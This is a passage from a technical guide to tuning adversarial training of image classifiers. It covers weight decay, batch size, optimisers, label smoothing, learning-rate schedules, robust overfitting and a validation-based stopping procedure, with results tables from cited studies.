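Raising weight decay from the smallest to the largest value adds almost six points of accuracy under AutoAttack on both networks. Clean accuracy on WRN-34-10 stays within 0.3 points. Someone who tuned that network on clean accuracy alone would choose 2 × 10⁻⁴ and lose 3.5 points of robust accuracy. Weight decay also made little difference to the final clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

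The effect carries over to other training methods, though its size varies. Raising weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ in TRADES, with batch normalisation kept in eval mode, added 2.3 points under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10 and 3.8 on WRN-34-20. This put TRADES ahead of every entry on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time that used no extra data. The same change added only 1.1 points to the single-step method of Wong and colleagues and 1.4 to "free" adversarial training, which reuses gradients to save compute. Those runs lasted 15 and 24 epochs, which may have given the difference less time to build up.

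### Why weight decay might matter

One SGD step without momentum changes the weights w as follows, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\nabla L + \lambda w)$$

Each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient. Momentum of 0.9 makes this shrinkage about ten times stronger. With that momentum, η = 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, weights shrink by about 0.05% per update, so a weight that the gradient no longer supports falls to roughly a third of its size in 2,000 updates. That is about five epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a batch size of 128, compared with about 26 epochs at λ = 1 × 10⁻⁴. These times become ten times longer after the learning rate drops tenfold, so in a 110-epoch run nearly all the shrinkage from weight decay happens before the first drop at epoch 100.

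In a layer that feeds into batch normalisation, the overall size of the weights hardly affects the output, because the normalisation rescales it. Weight decay still matters there because it shrinks the weights, and an update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. This is another reason the best weight decay depends on the learning rate.

Pang and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain in robustness. One is overfitting. They observed directly that a network with a small weight decay learned faster at first, but its robust test accuracy also began to fall earlier. Overfitting cannot be the full explanation, because their figures come from each network's best checkpoint, so a decline after the peak does not affect them. They also tested the two smaller weight decays with learning-rate drops at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. These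 networks matched the clean accuracy of the network trained with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ but remained less robust.

Their other explanation is that a suitable weight decay leaves a wider margin between the images and the decision boundary. They plotted the network's predictions around individual images, along the direction of a PGD perturbation and along a random direction, and the region of correct answers was larger with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a network that still answers correctly after a PGD step has, almost by definition, a wide region of correct answers in that direction. The plots therefore mostly show the same robustness in another form. The reason smaller weights would widen the margin is still a conjecture.

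More weight decay does not help in every training regime. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies robustness that emerges late in very long training. It sets weight decay to zero in most experiments because Humayun and colleagues found in 2024 that weight decay delays the effect. This makes it harder to regard small weights as a general cause of robustness, but it does not contradict the results above, because the paper's test budget is only 0.0025, less than a tenth of 8/255.

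### Batch size and the linear scaling rule

A larger batch means fewer updates per epoch, and the linear scaling rule compensates by multiplying the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Pang and colleagues trained with four batch sizes for 110 epochs, both with the learning rate fixed at 0.1 and with the rule. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10; they did not report accuracy under AutoAttack for this comparison.

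| Batch size | ResNet-18, rate 0.1 | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, rate 0.1 | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.3% | 52.5% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| 128 | 53.6% | – | 56.6% | – |
| 256 | 52.2% | 52.5% | 52.9% | 56.1% |
| 512 | 50.7% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 55.5% |

At a batch size of 512, scaling recovers 5.3 points on the wide network and 2.7 on the small one. As with weight decay, the loss of robustness does not show up in clean accuracy. On WRN-34-10 without scaling, clean accuracy rises from 86.1% at a batch size of 128 to 86.3% at 512, while robust accuracy falls by more than six points.

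The drop in accuracy on the wide network may be largely a weight-decay effect. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate cuts the number of updates per epoch to a quarter, so the weights shrink about as much per epoch as they would with a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. The run's PGD-10 accuracy of 50.2% lies between the 49.5% and 52.1% measured at weight decays of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. A batch size of 256 corresponds to a weight decay of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and its accuracy of 52.9% also lies between those measured at the neighbouring weight decays. The match is suggestive, but fewer updates also mean less learning, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A run at 512 with a larger weight decay instead of a larger learning rate would separate them. Weight decay also does not explain why a batch size of 64 is worse than 128 even with a scaled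 learning rate.

For most people, it makes sense to keep the batch size at 128, and to scale the learning rate if memory or speed requires another size.

### SGD, Adam and AdamW

Adam is an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and AdamW is a version that applies weight decay apart from the gradient. Both did clearly worse than SGD in the same study:

| Optimiser | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
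|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 82.5% | 48.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 82.8% | 48.2% | 86.8% | 51.9% |
| Adam | 83.2% | 44.0% | 81.0% | 46.5% |
| AdamW | 81.7% | 42.4% | 80.7% | 45.8% |

Two other variants of SGD, which centre the gradients around zero, came within about half a point of plain momentum in accuracy under AutoAttack, so the choice among forms of SGD hardly matters.

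The evidence against Adam is weaker. Pang and colleagues list one initial learning rate for Adam and AdamW, 0.0001, and no separate weight decay. If they kept the default of 5 × 10⁻⁴, each AdamW update shrank the weights by a fraction of only 5 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.2% in total over 110 epochs. AdamW would then have run with practically no weight decay, and the results for SGD suggest how much that hurts performance. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser. For instance, *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025), which deals with ordinary training, scales AdamW's weight decay by a factor of 1/25 to compare Adam and AdamW fairly.

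The same work found that test error rose with batch size for both optimisers, even with the best of three learning rates at each size. Someone who needs Adam, perhaps because an architecture trains poorly with SGD, should therefore not reuse the values or the scaling rule from the SGD experiments. For convolutional networks of CIFAR size, the evidence supports SGD with a momentum of 0.9.

### Batch-normalisation mode, label smoothing and activation

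The remaining hyper-parameters in the study had much smaller effects. Switching batch normalisation from train to eval mode while generating the training attack raised clean accuracy on all six architectures tested, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. AutoAttack accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.2 points, which is close to the noise. The switch costs nothing and is worth making for the clean accuracy alone. (Warming up the learning rate or the budget made little difference.)

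Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class below 1, raised AutoAttack accuracy by up to 0.7 points on ResNet-18, with smoothing of 0.2 to 0.3, and by up to 0.8 points on WRN-34-10, with smoothing of 0.2. At 0.4, the gain on ResNet-18 was less than half as large. Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps because it brings the network's confidence closer to its true accuracy of 80 to 85%, but they did not test this.

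Smoothing can also produce gradient masking, so they ran further attacks on the ResNet-18 networks. Under 1,000 PGD steps with ten restarts, a smoothing of 0.2 raised accuracy by 0.6 points when the attack maximised cross-entropy and by 0.35 when it maximised a margin between class scores. At 0.4, the cross-entropy attack still showed a 0.65-point gain, but the margin attack showed a small loss. Someone who tuned against cross-entropy PGD alone would therefore smooth too much.

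The activation function is the non-linear operation that each unit applies to its input. The usual one, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. On ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, Softplus raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.4 points. On the wide networks it raised accuracy by at most half a point, and on WRN-34-20 with TRADES it lowered accuracy slightly. Pang and colleagues infer that smoothness helps more when a network has little capacity.

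They also concluded that networks on CIFAR-10 do better with activations that never go below zero, since ELU, CELU, SELU and Tanh all did worse than ReLU. But they trained these four networks with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the default, because the networks trained much worse at 5 × 10⁻⁴. A low weight decay reduces a ReLU network's robustness by several points, so it may explain part of the gap. The results do show that the best weight decay can change tenfold with the activation function.

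The gains from these smaller changes are not additive. On WRN-34-10 in train mode, Softplus alone and a smoothing of 0.1 alone each gave 52.7% under AutoAttack, and both together gave 53.0%. Switching the combination to eval mode lowered this to 52.2%, the same as the default.

### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed weight decay pulls on the weights with the same relative strength throughout training, while the gradient that opposes it grows and shrinks. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (published at NeurIPS in 2023), fix the ratio between the two forces instead. At each update t they compute

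$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\lVert \nabla w_t \rVert}{\lVert w_t \rVert}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(\nabla w_t + \lambda_t w_t)$$

where ∇w is the gradient of the adversarial loss, the bars denote the length of a vector over the whole network, and λ_awd is the hyper-parameter to tune. Suppose that λ_awd is 0.022 and the weights have length 10. When the gradient has length 0.5, λ is 0.0011, and when the gradient falls to 0.1, λ falls to 0.00022. In both cases the pull of weight decay is 2.2% of the pull of the gradient. The method smooths λ slightly from one update to the next, treats it as a constant when computing gradients, and adds almost no compute.

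The motivation for adaptive weight decay came from a sweep of fixed weight-decay values on CIFAR-10. Small values led to robust overfitting, and large ones prevented the network from fitting even the training data. The best value, 0.00089, still showed some overfitting. Ghiasi and colleagues argue that an adaptive penalty grows when gradients are large, which should keep the network out of steep minima and stop it from fitting difficult images late in training. The improved learning curves are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

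They tuned both kinds of weight decay on six datasets, trying up to twice as many values for the fixed kind. They trained against PGD-7, using WRN-28-10 on the two CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet-18 on the other three.

| Dataset | Fixed, clean | Fixed, AutoAttack | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 45.2% | 87.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 22.5% | 61.4% | 27.2% |
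| Tiny ImageNet | 47.9% | 16.7% | 48.5% | 19.7% |
| SVHN | 92.0% | 44.2% | 93.0% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 84.0% | 78.7% | 85.4% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 91.0% | 32.4% | 90.4% | 39.2% |

Robust accuracy rose on all six datasets, and clean accuracy on all but Flowers. However, the fixed baselines are weak. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got 43.2% under AutoAttack with the best fixed weight decay and 46.9% with the adaptive method. Pang and colleagues got 48.5% from the same architecture with weight decay fixed at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The two set-ups differ in several ways: Ghiasi and colleagues used seven attack steps instead of ten, held back a tenth of the training images for validation, and lowered the learning rate smoothly over 200 epochs. Even so, the adaptive method scored lower than Pang and colleagues' fixed setting,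 so part of its gain may come from correcting for a schedule that leads to overfitting.

Their results for different training lengths support this reading. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, the gain was 1.5 points after 50 epochs, 4.6 after 100 and 4.3 after both 200 and 300. The tuned fixed values gave their best robust accuracy, 48.0%, in the 50-epoch run. It is still unclear whether adaptive weight decay helps when a good fixed value is already used and training is short or stopped at the right time.

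Adaptive weight decay makes tuning easier. Across perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and training lengths from 50 to 300 epochs, the best fixed weight decay on the two CIFAR datasets ranged from 0.00028 to 0.00281, a factor of ten. A single adaptive value of about 0.022 beat the tuned fixed value in every case. In ordinary training, the adaptive method was also less sensitive to the learning rate. On CIFAR-100, the two methods were equal at the usual rate of 0.1, but at 1.0 networks with fixed weight decay reached only 7.9% clean accuracy, compared with 77.6% for those with adaptive weight decay.

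Adaptive weight decay still needs tuning. The best λ_awd ranged from 0.014 on FashionMNIST to 0.067 on Flowers. On ImageNet, where the network underfits, it was 0.0007, and the gain over the best fixed weight decay was only 0.1 points. Ghiasi and colleagues recommend tuning λ_awd for each dataset and architecture.

In a side experiment, they trained CIFAR-100 networks with ASAM, an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss. AutoAttack accuracy was 22.6% at a weight decay of 0.0005, the best value for SGD, and 26.4% at 0.0028, the value found by searching again with ASAM. Comparing the two optimisers only at 0.0005 would have understated ASAM's accuracy by nearly four points.

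### Weight decay in place of adversarial training

If weight decay has so large an effect, it might seem able to do the whole job. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, came close to claiming this and called weight decay the sounder instrument. Their argument starts from a linear classifier with labels y of +1 or −1. If d(x) is the signed distance of an input from the decision boundary, and ζ(z) = log(1 + e^{−z}), the ordinary loss on that input is

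$$\zeta\big(\lVert w\rVert\, y\,d(x)\big)$$

Adversarial training with budget ε in the Euclidean norm changes it to

$$\zeta\big(\lVert w\rVert\,(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon)\big)$$

Adversarial training shifts every input by ε towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. If ε exceeds the typical distance to the boundary, nearly all the data ends up on the wrong side and training breaks down. Weight decay reduces ‖w‖, which stretches the loss so that inputs already on the right side still contribute to it. It has no such threshold, though too much weight decay leads to underfitting.

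Galloway and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported a 99% error rate for an undefended classifier under this attack. Starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and training with weight decay, Galloway's team got 59%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. Training on FGSM examples gave an error of about 29%. An extreme penalty on the absolute size of the weights lowered the error to 25%, but they warned against treating that single number as evidence of robustness. Their main argument concerned other attacks. The FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy fell to chance when they altered some 20 well-chosen pixels, while the classifier with ordinary weight decay lost accuracy slowly under both kinds of attack. They also reported that a small CIFAR-10 network, with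 0.4% of the parameters of a wide residual network, was competitive against ℓ∞ attacks.

Later results support the warning about tuning for a single threat model but contradict the claim that weight decay can replace adversarial training, at least for deep networks. The cleanly trained SVHN network of Duesterwald and colleagues had almost no accuracy under PGD. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) varied weight decay from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and tested the networks on adversarial examples made with other networks, which are normally easier to withstand than a white-box attack. At all values from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻³, accuracy under this attack was 1% or less. At 10⁻² it was 11%, and clean accuracy had dropped from 95% to 79%. There seems to be no published test of Galloway's CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack, so the refutation is indirect. Even so, the gains that Pang and colleagues measured all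 came from adding weight decay to adversarial training.

### Starting values, ranges and an order of tuning

The 2020 recipe is still in use. Wang and Liu trained in 2025 with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and cited Pang's study for their 110-epoch schedule. The PGD-AT and TRADES baselines for ResNet-18 in *Robust Alignment* (2026) match Wang and Liu's to within rounding, which suggests that the same setting carried over. However, following the recipe does not guarantee the same result. For PGD-AT on ResNet-18, Wang and Liu got 46.7% under AutoAttack, 1.8 points below the original study, a gap larger than any gain from label smoothing or Softplus.

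For a convolutional network on CIFAR-sized data, the evidence supports the following plan:

| Hyper-parameter | Start | Search | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD, momentum 0.9 | None | Measured, though Adam had little tuning |
| Batch size | 128 | None; scale the learning rate if it changes | Measured on two networks |
| Batch normalisation during the attack | Eval mode | None | Measured on six networks |
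| Weight decay | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, doubling each time | Measured on several networks, methods and datasets |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | Mostly convention |
| Label smoothing | 0 | 0.1 and 0.2 | Measured; gain below one point |
| Activation | ReLU | Softplus on small networks | Measured; little gain on wide ones |
| Adaptive weight decay | Off | λ_awd from 0.014 to 0.07 | One paper, with weak baselines |

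The evidence is weakest for the learning rate. Fourteen of the 21 implementations used 0.1, but for SGD, Pang and colleagues changed it only when they also changed the batch size. The evidence that it interacts with weight decay comes from the update rule and from ordinary training, where Ghiasi and colleagues ran a grid search over both and found that the best value of each depends on the other.

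The sizes of the effects suggest an order for tuning, though nobody seems to have compared it with any other. The first step is to fix the optimiser, batch size and batch-normalisation mode, and run the four values of weight decay at a learning rate of 0.1. If the best value is at the end of the range, the range needs extending, since the best fixed value on CIFAR-100 was sometimes close to 3 × 10⁻³. The next step is to try learning rates of 0.05 and 0.2 with the best weight decay and its two neighbours, which takes six more runs. Label smoothing and Softplus come last because their gains are small enough to need repeated runs. Robust accuracy is the score for every run, and weight decay needs another search after any change of optimiser, activation function or training length.

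## Learning-rate schedule, training length and when to stop

People who train ordinary image classifiers usually let training run for as long as their compute budget allows, because test accuracy keeps rising or levels off. In adversarial training, long runs can substantially reduce robust test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

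They named this gradual decline robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Data | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy from best to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | +1.4 |
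| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | −13.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 6.6 to 8.2 points, so the drop can't be detected from the clean curve. The ImageNet result is less exact because Rice and colleagues continued training a released network instead of training one from scratch, and its accuracy swung widely between the last epochs.

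TRADES lost 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 between its best and final epochs, and single-step training lost 6.1. This decline is separate from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that can also occur in single-step training. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network did not prevent the decline. Its peak rose to 58.2%, but it still ended seven points below that peak.

Robust overfitting also distorted comparisons between methods. The published TRADES code stops one epoch after its first learning-rate drop, close to the peak, whereas most PGD-AT baselines ran to the end. When Rice and colleagues also took the best checkpoint from PGD-AT, it reached 57.7% accuracy under the TRADES paper's attack, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Their conclusion that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD-AT was a little too strong. With checkpoint selection and the same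 weight decay for both methods, Pang and colleagues found TRADES ahead under AutoAttack by 0.5 points on ResNet-18 and 1.6 on WRN-34-10.

### Step, cosine and cyclic schedules

Of the 21 implementations that Pang and colleagues surveyed, 18 lowered the learning rate in steps, two followed a cosine curve and one used a single cycle. Rice and colleagues compared five schedules on a variant of ResNet-18. The last column below shows the number of epochs at a rate of 0.01 or less, calculated from their descriptions.

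| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs at 0.01 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150 | 100 of 200 |
| Linear | 0.1 until epoch 100, down to 0.01 by epoch 150, then constant | 50 of 200 |
| Many small steps | 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs | 50 of 500 |
| Cosine | 0.1 at the start, 0 at the end, along half a cosine wave | 41 of 200 |
| Cyclic | Up from 0 to 0.2 at epoch 80, then down to 0 | 10 of 200 (4 at the start, 6 at the end) |

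The step schedule had the highest peak, at 53.3%. The smoother schedules spread out the sudden improvement that follows a large drop in the learning rate, and overfitting set in before they reached the same level. Most of them peaked well before the end of training, but the cyclic schedule peaked close to it, which fits the last column if overfitting needs many epochs at a low rate. The SVHN result is also consistent with overfitting at low rates, because training there began at 0.01 and the network overfitted before any drop. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting starts once the rate is below some threshold.

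A cyclic schedule of the right length can therefore work without checkpoint selection. In single-step training, a 50-epoch cyclic run ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with a step schedule (46.3%). But the length becomes a sensitive hyper-parameter, because too few epochs leave the network undertrained and too many cause overfitting again. With PGD-AT, lengthening the cycle from 200 to 300 epochs lowered both the best and the final robust accuracy.

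Rice and colleagues also tuned the step schedule, changing one value at a time:

| Value changed | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (0.1, dropping to 0.01 at epoch 100) | 53.3% |
| Drop at epoch 60 / 80 | 52.6% / 53.1% |
| Starting rate 0.06 / 0.08 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 52.6% / 53.3% / 51.3% / 49.0% |
| Rate after the drop 0.006 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 54.0% / 52.2% / 50.7% |

The starting-rate row is the most direct support for the conventional 0.1, and it suggests that values above 0.2 are not worth trying at a batch size of 128. Dropping the rate at epoch 60 loses 0.7 points but shortens training by about 40%, which is worthwhile for trial runs. Using a rate of 0.006 after the drop gains no more than 0.7 points, and this may be noise, since these look like single runs scored at their best epoch.

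Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. This schedule acts as early stopping because it ends before most of the decline in robust accuracy can happen, but they still kept the best checkpoint.

### Warming up the learning rate and the budget

Pang and colleagues tried warming up the learning rate and the training budget ε from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

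| Warm-up | ResNet-18, rate | ResNet-18, ε | WRN-34-10, rate | WRN-34-10, ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 48.5% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| 10 epochs | 48.3% | 48.4% | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| 15 epochs | 48.1% | 48.2% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| 20 epochs | 48.4% | 48.5% | 51.8% | 51.7% |

All twelve warm-up runs score slightly below the baseline in robust accuracy, each by less than half a point. The drop looks systematic, but each network has only one baseline run, and a baseline that scored high by chance would produce the same pattern. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the wide network and hardly changed on the small one.

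At the usual perturbation budget, warm-up is not worth including in the search. But a small network trained with a large budget may need a gradual increase in ε to learn at all. The cyclic schedule also includes a learning-rate warm-up, and Wong and colleagues considered that schedule important to their fast training.

A related idea is to strengthen the attack as training proceeds. One method ends each PGD attack soon after the network makes a mistake, and increases the number of steps allowed at two later epochs. Pang and colleagues found that this raised clean accuracy by 2.2 to 4.0 points and lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by at most 1.1 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.9 to 2.8 points, so the method trades robustness for clean accuracy, and PGD-10 understates the loss.

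### Regularisers, augmentation and extra data

The standard remedies for overfitting do less than stopping at the right time. Rice and colleagues tuned several of them on the ResNet-18 variant, with these results under PGD-10:

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
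| Weight decay (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

(For early stopping, the final figure comes from the checkpoint chosen on validation images. The paper gives two different final values for weight decay.) Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Both slow the decline, but their best checkpoints score within half a point of early stopping alone. Stronger weight penalties did remove the overfitting, but the network then fitted even the training data poorly.

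Extra data is the exception. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and filled half of each batch with them. The best checkpoint's robust accuracy was 6.5 points higher than with early stopping alone. Robust accuracy no longer declined steadily late in training, but it fluctuated by almost ten points from epoch to epoch. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about half a point, so the fluctuations reflect real differences between checkpoints, and choosing a checkpoint using validation data should recover much of the gain.

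The decline probably disappears because the network trains on the extra images less often. In a 200-epoch run, it trains on each CIFAR-10 image 200 times but each extra image only about 20 times, so it has less opportunity to memorise the extra ones. Training can therefore safely run longer with more data, and it has to, because each of these epochs takes twice the compute. The same reasoning applies to synthetic images from a generative model if they are varied enough to count as new. Rice and colleagues tested only real images, so a run with synthetic data needs its own validation curve to determine how long it should last.

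### Why robust overfitting happens

One explanation for robust overfitting is that the loss surface around the weights becomes sharper during training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) measures this sharpness by how fast the adversarial loss rises when the weights move a short way in a random direction, recomputing the attacks for each moved network. In a 200-epoch run, the surface stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then grew steadily sharper. By the end, the network resisted attacks on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. Sharpness and this gap also rose together on other architectures, datasets and schedules, and methods with flatter surfaces had smaller gaps. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) adds that most remedies for robust overfitting find flatter minima, as does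 its own method of softening the training labels.

These are mostly correlations, and flatness is not sufficient for robustness. The early-stopped network had the flattest surface in the comparison but not the best test robustness, because it resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images.

A more recent explanation is that particular training images are the cause. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and attacked the training images at each network's best epoch. All 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 images. They call these images unlearnable, but which images qualify depends on the architecture, since the count was 8,979 for a smaller network and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. They argue that the network first learns features that generalise, and that once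 it classifies most images well, much of the remaining gradient comes from the unlearnable ones, which it can fit only by memorising their noise.

Their best evidence is that when they gave the unlearnable images random labels, the network still fitted nearly all of them, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images badly damaged robustness. Replacing up to 20% of a training set of learnable images with unlearnable ones made the overfitting worse. They also prove that such a decline in robust accuracy must occur in a two-layer network, but the proof assumes that the network cannot detect the useful feature in the unlearnable images, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, not that it operates in ResNet-18.

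The number of unlearnable images cannot be the full explanation. A wide residual network with 28 layers had only 1,697 of them, yet the network of that design lost 8.2 points in Rice's experiment. Wide networks may have fewer such images but more capacity to memorise them. Memorisation and a sharper loss surface are also compatible explanations, because fitting individual images by their noise could sharpen the loss surface, though that link is a conjecture.

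Lee and Chung also compared the best and last checkpoints image by image on the test set, under PGD-20 and averaged over ten seeds:

| Result under attack | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at both checkpoints | 34.4% | 40.2% |
| Correct at the best, wrong at the last | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Wrong at the best, correct at the last | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Wrong at both | 52.1% | 48.7% |

For PGD-AT, the net fall of 6.9 points is a loss of 10.2 offset by a gain of 3.3, so late training still makes some images robust but removes robustness from more than three times as many. Both methods score lower than in Rice's experiments, partly because the weight decay was 2 × 10⁻⁴. Without an attack, the last network still classified over 95% of the lost images correctly, and its accuracy on them fell to near zero as the attack budget rose to 8/255. The fall to zero follows from how Lee and Chung selected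 these images, but the high clean accuracy shows that the decision boundary has moved too close to them without crossing most of them.

Softer training targets reduce overfitting. A new ResNet-18 that learned from the predictions of the best checkpoint overfitted less, while one that learned from the last checkpoint overfitted more. Across five such distillation methods, the average drop from the best to the last checkpoint was 0.5 points with a teacher that was uncertain about the unlearnable images and 7.2 points with a confident teacher, even though the confident teacher was more robust. Robust accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose a teacher.

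### Weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and updates it after every training step:

$$\bar w \leftarrow d\,\bar w + (1-d)\,w$$

Training continues on the current weights w, while evaluation uses their running average w̄. Averaging adds one setting, the decay d, and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − d) updates. With CIFAR-10 and a batch size of 128, this is about half an epoch for d = 0.995 and about five epochs for d = 0.9995. Averaging adds almost no compute, but the batch-normalisation statistics need recalculating for the averaged weights. In the experiments in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), averaging gave no benefit without this step.

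That benefit concerned sudden collapse in single-step training, which averaging delayed by 6 to 24 epochs in four of eleven runs and prevented in the other seven. The evidence is weaker for robust overfitting. Lee and Chung list averaging among the partial remedies. In a comparison compiled by Wang and colleagues, PGD-AT with averaging scored about three points higher under AutoAttack than their own plain PGD-AT, but the two runs also differed in other ways. If robust accuracy declines over a hundred epochs, the accuracy of a five-epoch average also declines, only a few epochs later. Averaging smooths out noise between epochs and is worth its small overhead, but it does not replace a stopping rule.

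Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images, so that training favours flat regions of the loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert v_l\rVert \le \gamma \lVert w_l\rVert}\ \rho(w+v)$$

Here ρ is the adversarial loss, v is the change to the weights, and l is the layer index. The bound is relative because weights differ in scale between layers. If γ is 0.01 and a layer's weights have norm 10, v can move them by at most 0.1. For each batch, the method generates adversarial images with PGD, takes one gradient step on the weights to increase the batch's loss, and computes the training gradient at the shifted weights. It then removes the shift and applies that gradient to the original weights.

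The main setting to tune in AWP is γ. The number of weight steps and the number of rounds between image and weight attacks can also be set, but one of each is enough according to the method's inventors. The extra weight step adds about 3 forward passes to the 23 for PGD-AT, or 13% more compute, by Bartoldson and colleagues' operation count. The 2020 paper reports flatter loss surfaces and consistent robustness gains when AWP is added to existing methods. This is better evidence for the sharpness explanation than the correlations are, because AWP flattens the loss surface deliberately. AWP also makes the training data harder to fit, so a fair test requires retuning the training length with AWP on.

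### A stopping procedure

Rice and colleagues (2020) held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the checkpoint that scored highest. Its robust accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, 0.2 points below that of the best checkpoint chosen using the test images themselves. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) finds the same gap between the best and last checkpoints with Muon, a newer optimiser, and also recommends using robust validation accuracy to decide when to stop, rather than clean accuracy or a fixed number of epochs.

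In practice the procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside at least 1,000 training images for validation.
2. After each epoch, attack these images with PGD-10 at the test budget. If weight averaging is on, score the averaged weights.
3. Save the weights whenever robust validation accuracy reaches a new high.
4. In trial runs, stop once the accuracy has stayed clearly below its best for about ten epochs, but never before the first learning-rate drop, which usually brings the largest gain. (Ten is a rule of thumb.) In the final run, complete the schedule.
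5. Test the saved checkpoint and the last one, and report both.

Monitoring takes little compute. Attacking 1,000 images with PGD-10 takes about 21,000 forward passes, less than 2% of an epoch of PGD-AT. The main limit is random error, which is about 1.6 points for 1,000 images. That is small enough to detect an eight-point decline but too large to choose between two settings a point apart, for which 5,000 images or more would be better.

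Without such a rule, the CIFAR-10 network in Rice's first experiment would have lost 8.2 points of robust accuracy, more than the largest effect of weight decay under AutoAttack, and training would have made it worse over nearly half of its 200 epochs. Comparing methods at a fixed last epoch can also reverse their ranking. TRADES was ahead of PGD-AT by 49.4% to 48.6% at the end of training, but PGD-AT was ahead by 56.8% to 55.0% when both were compared at their best checkpoints.

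## Avoiding sudden collapse in single-step training

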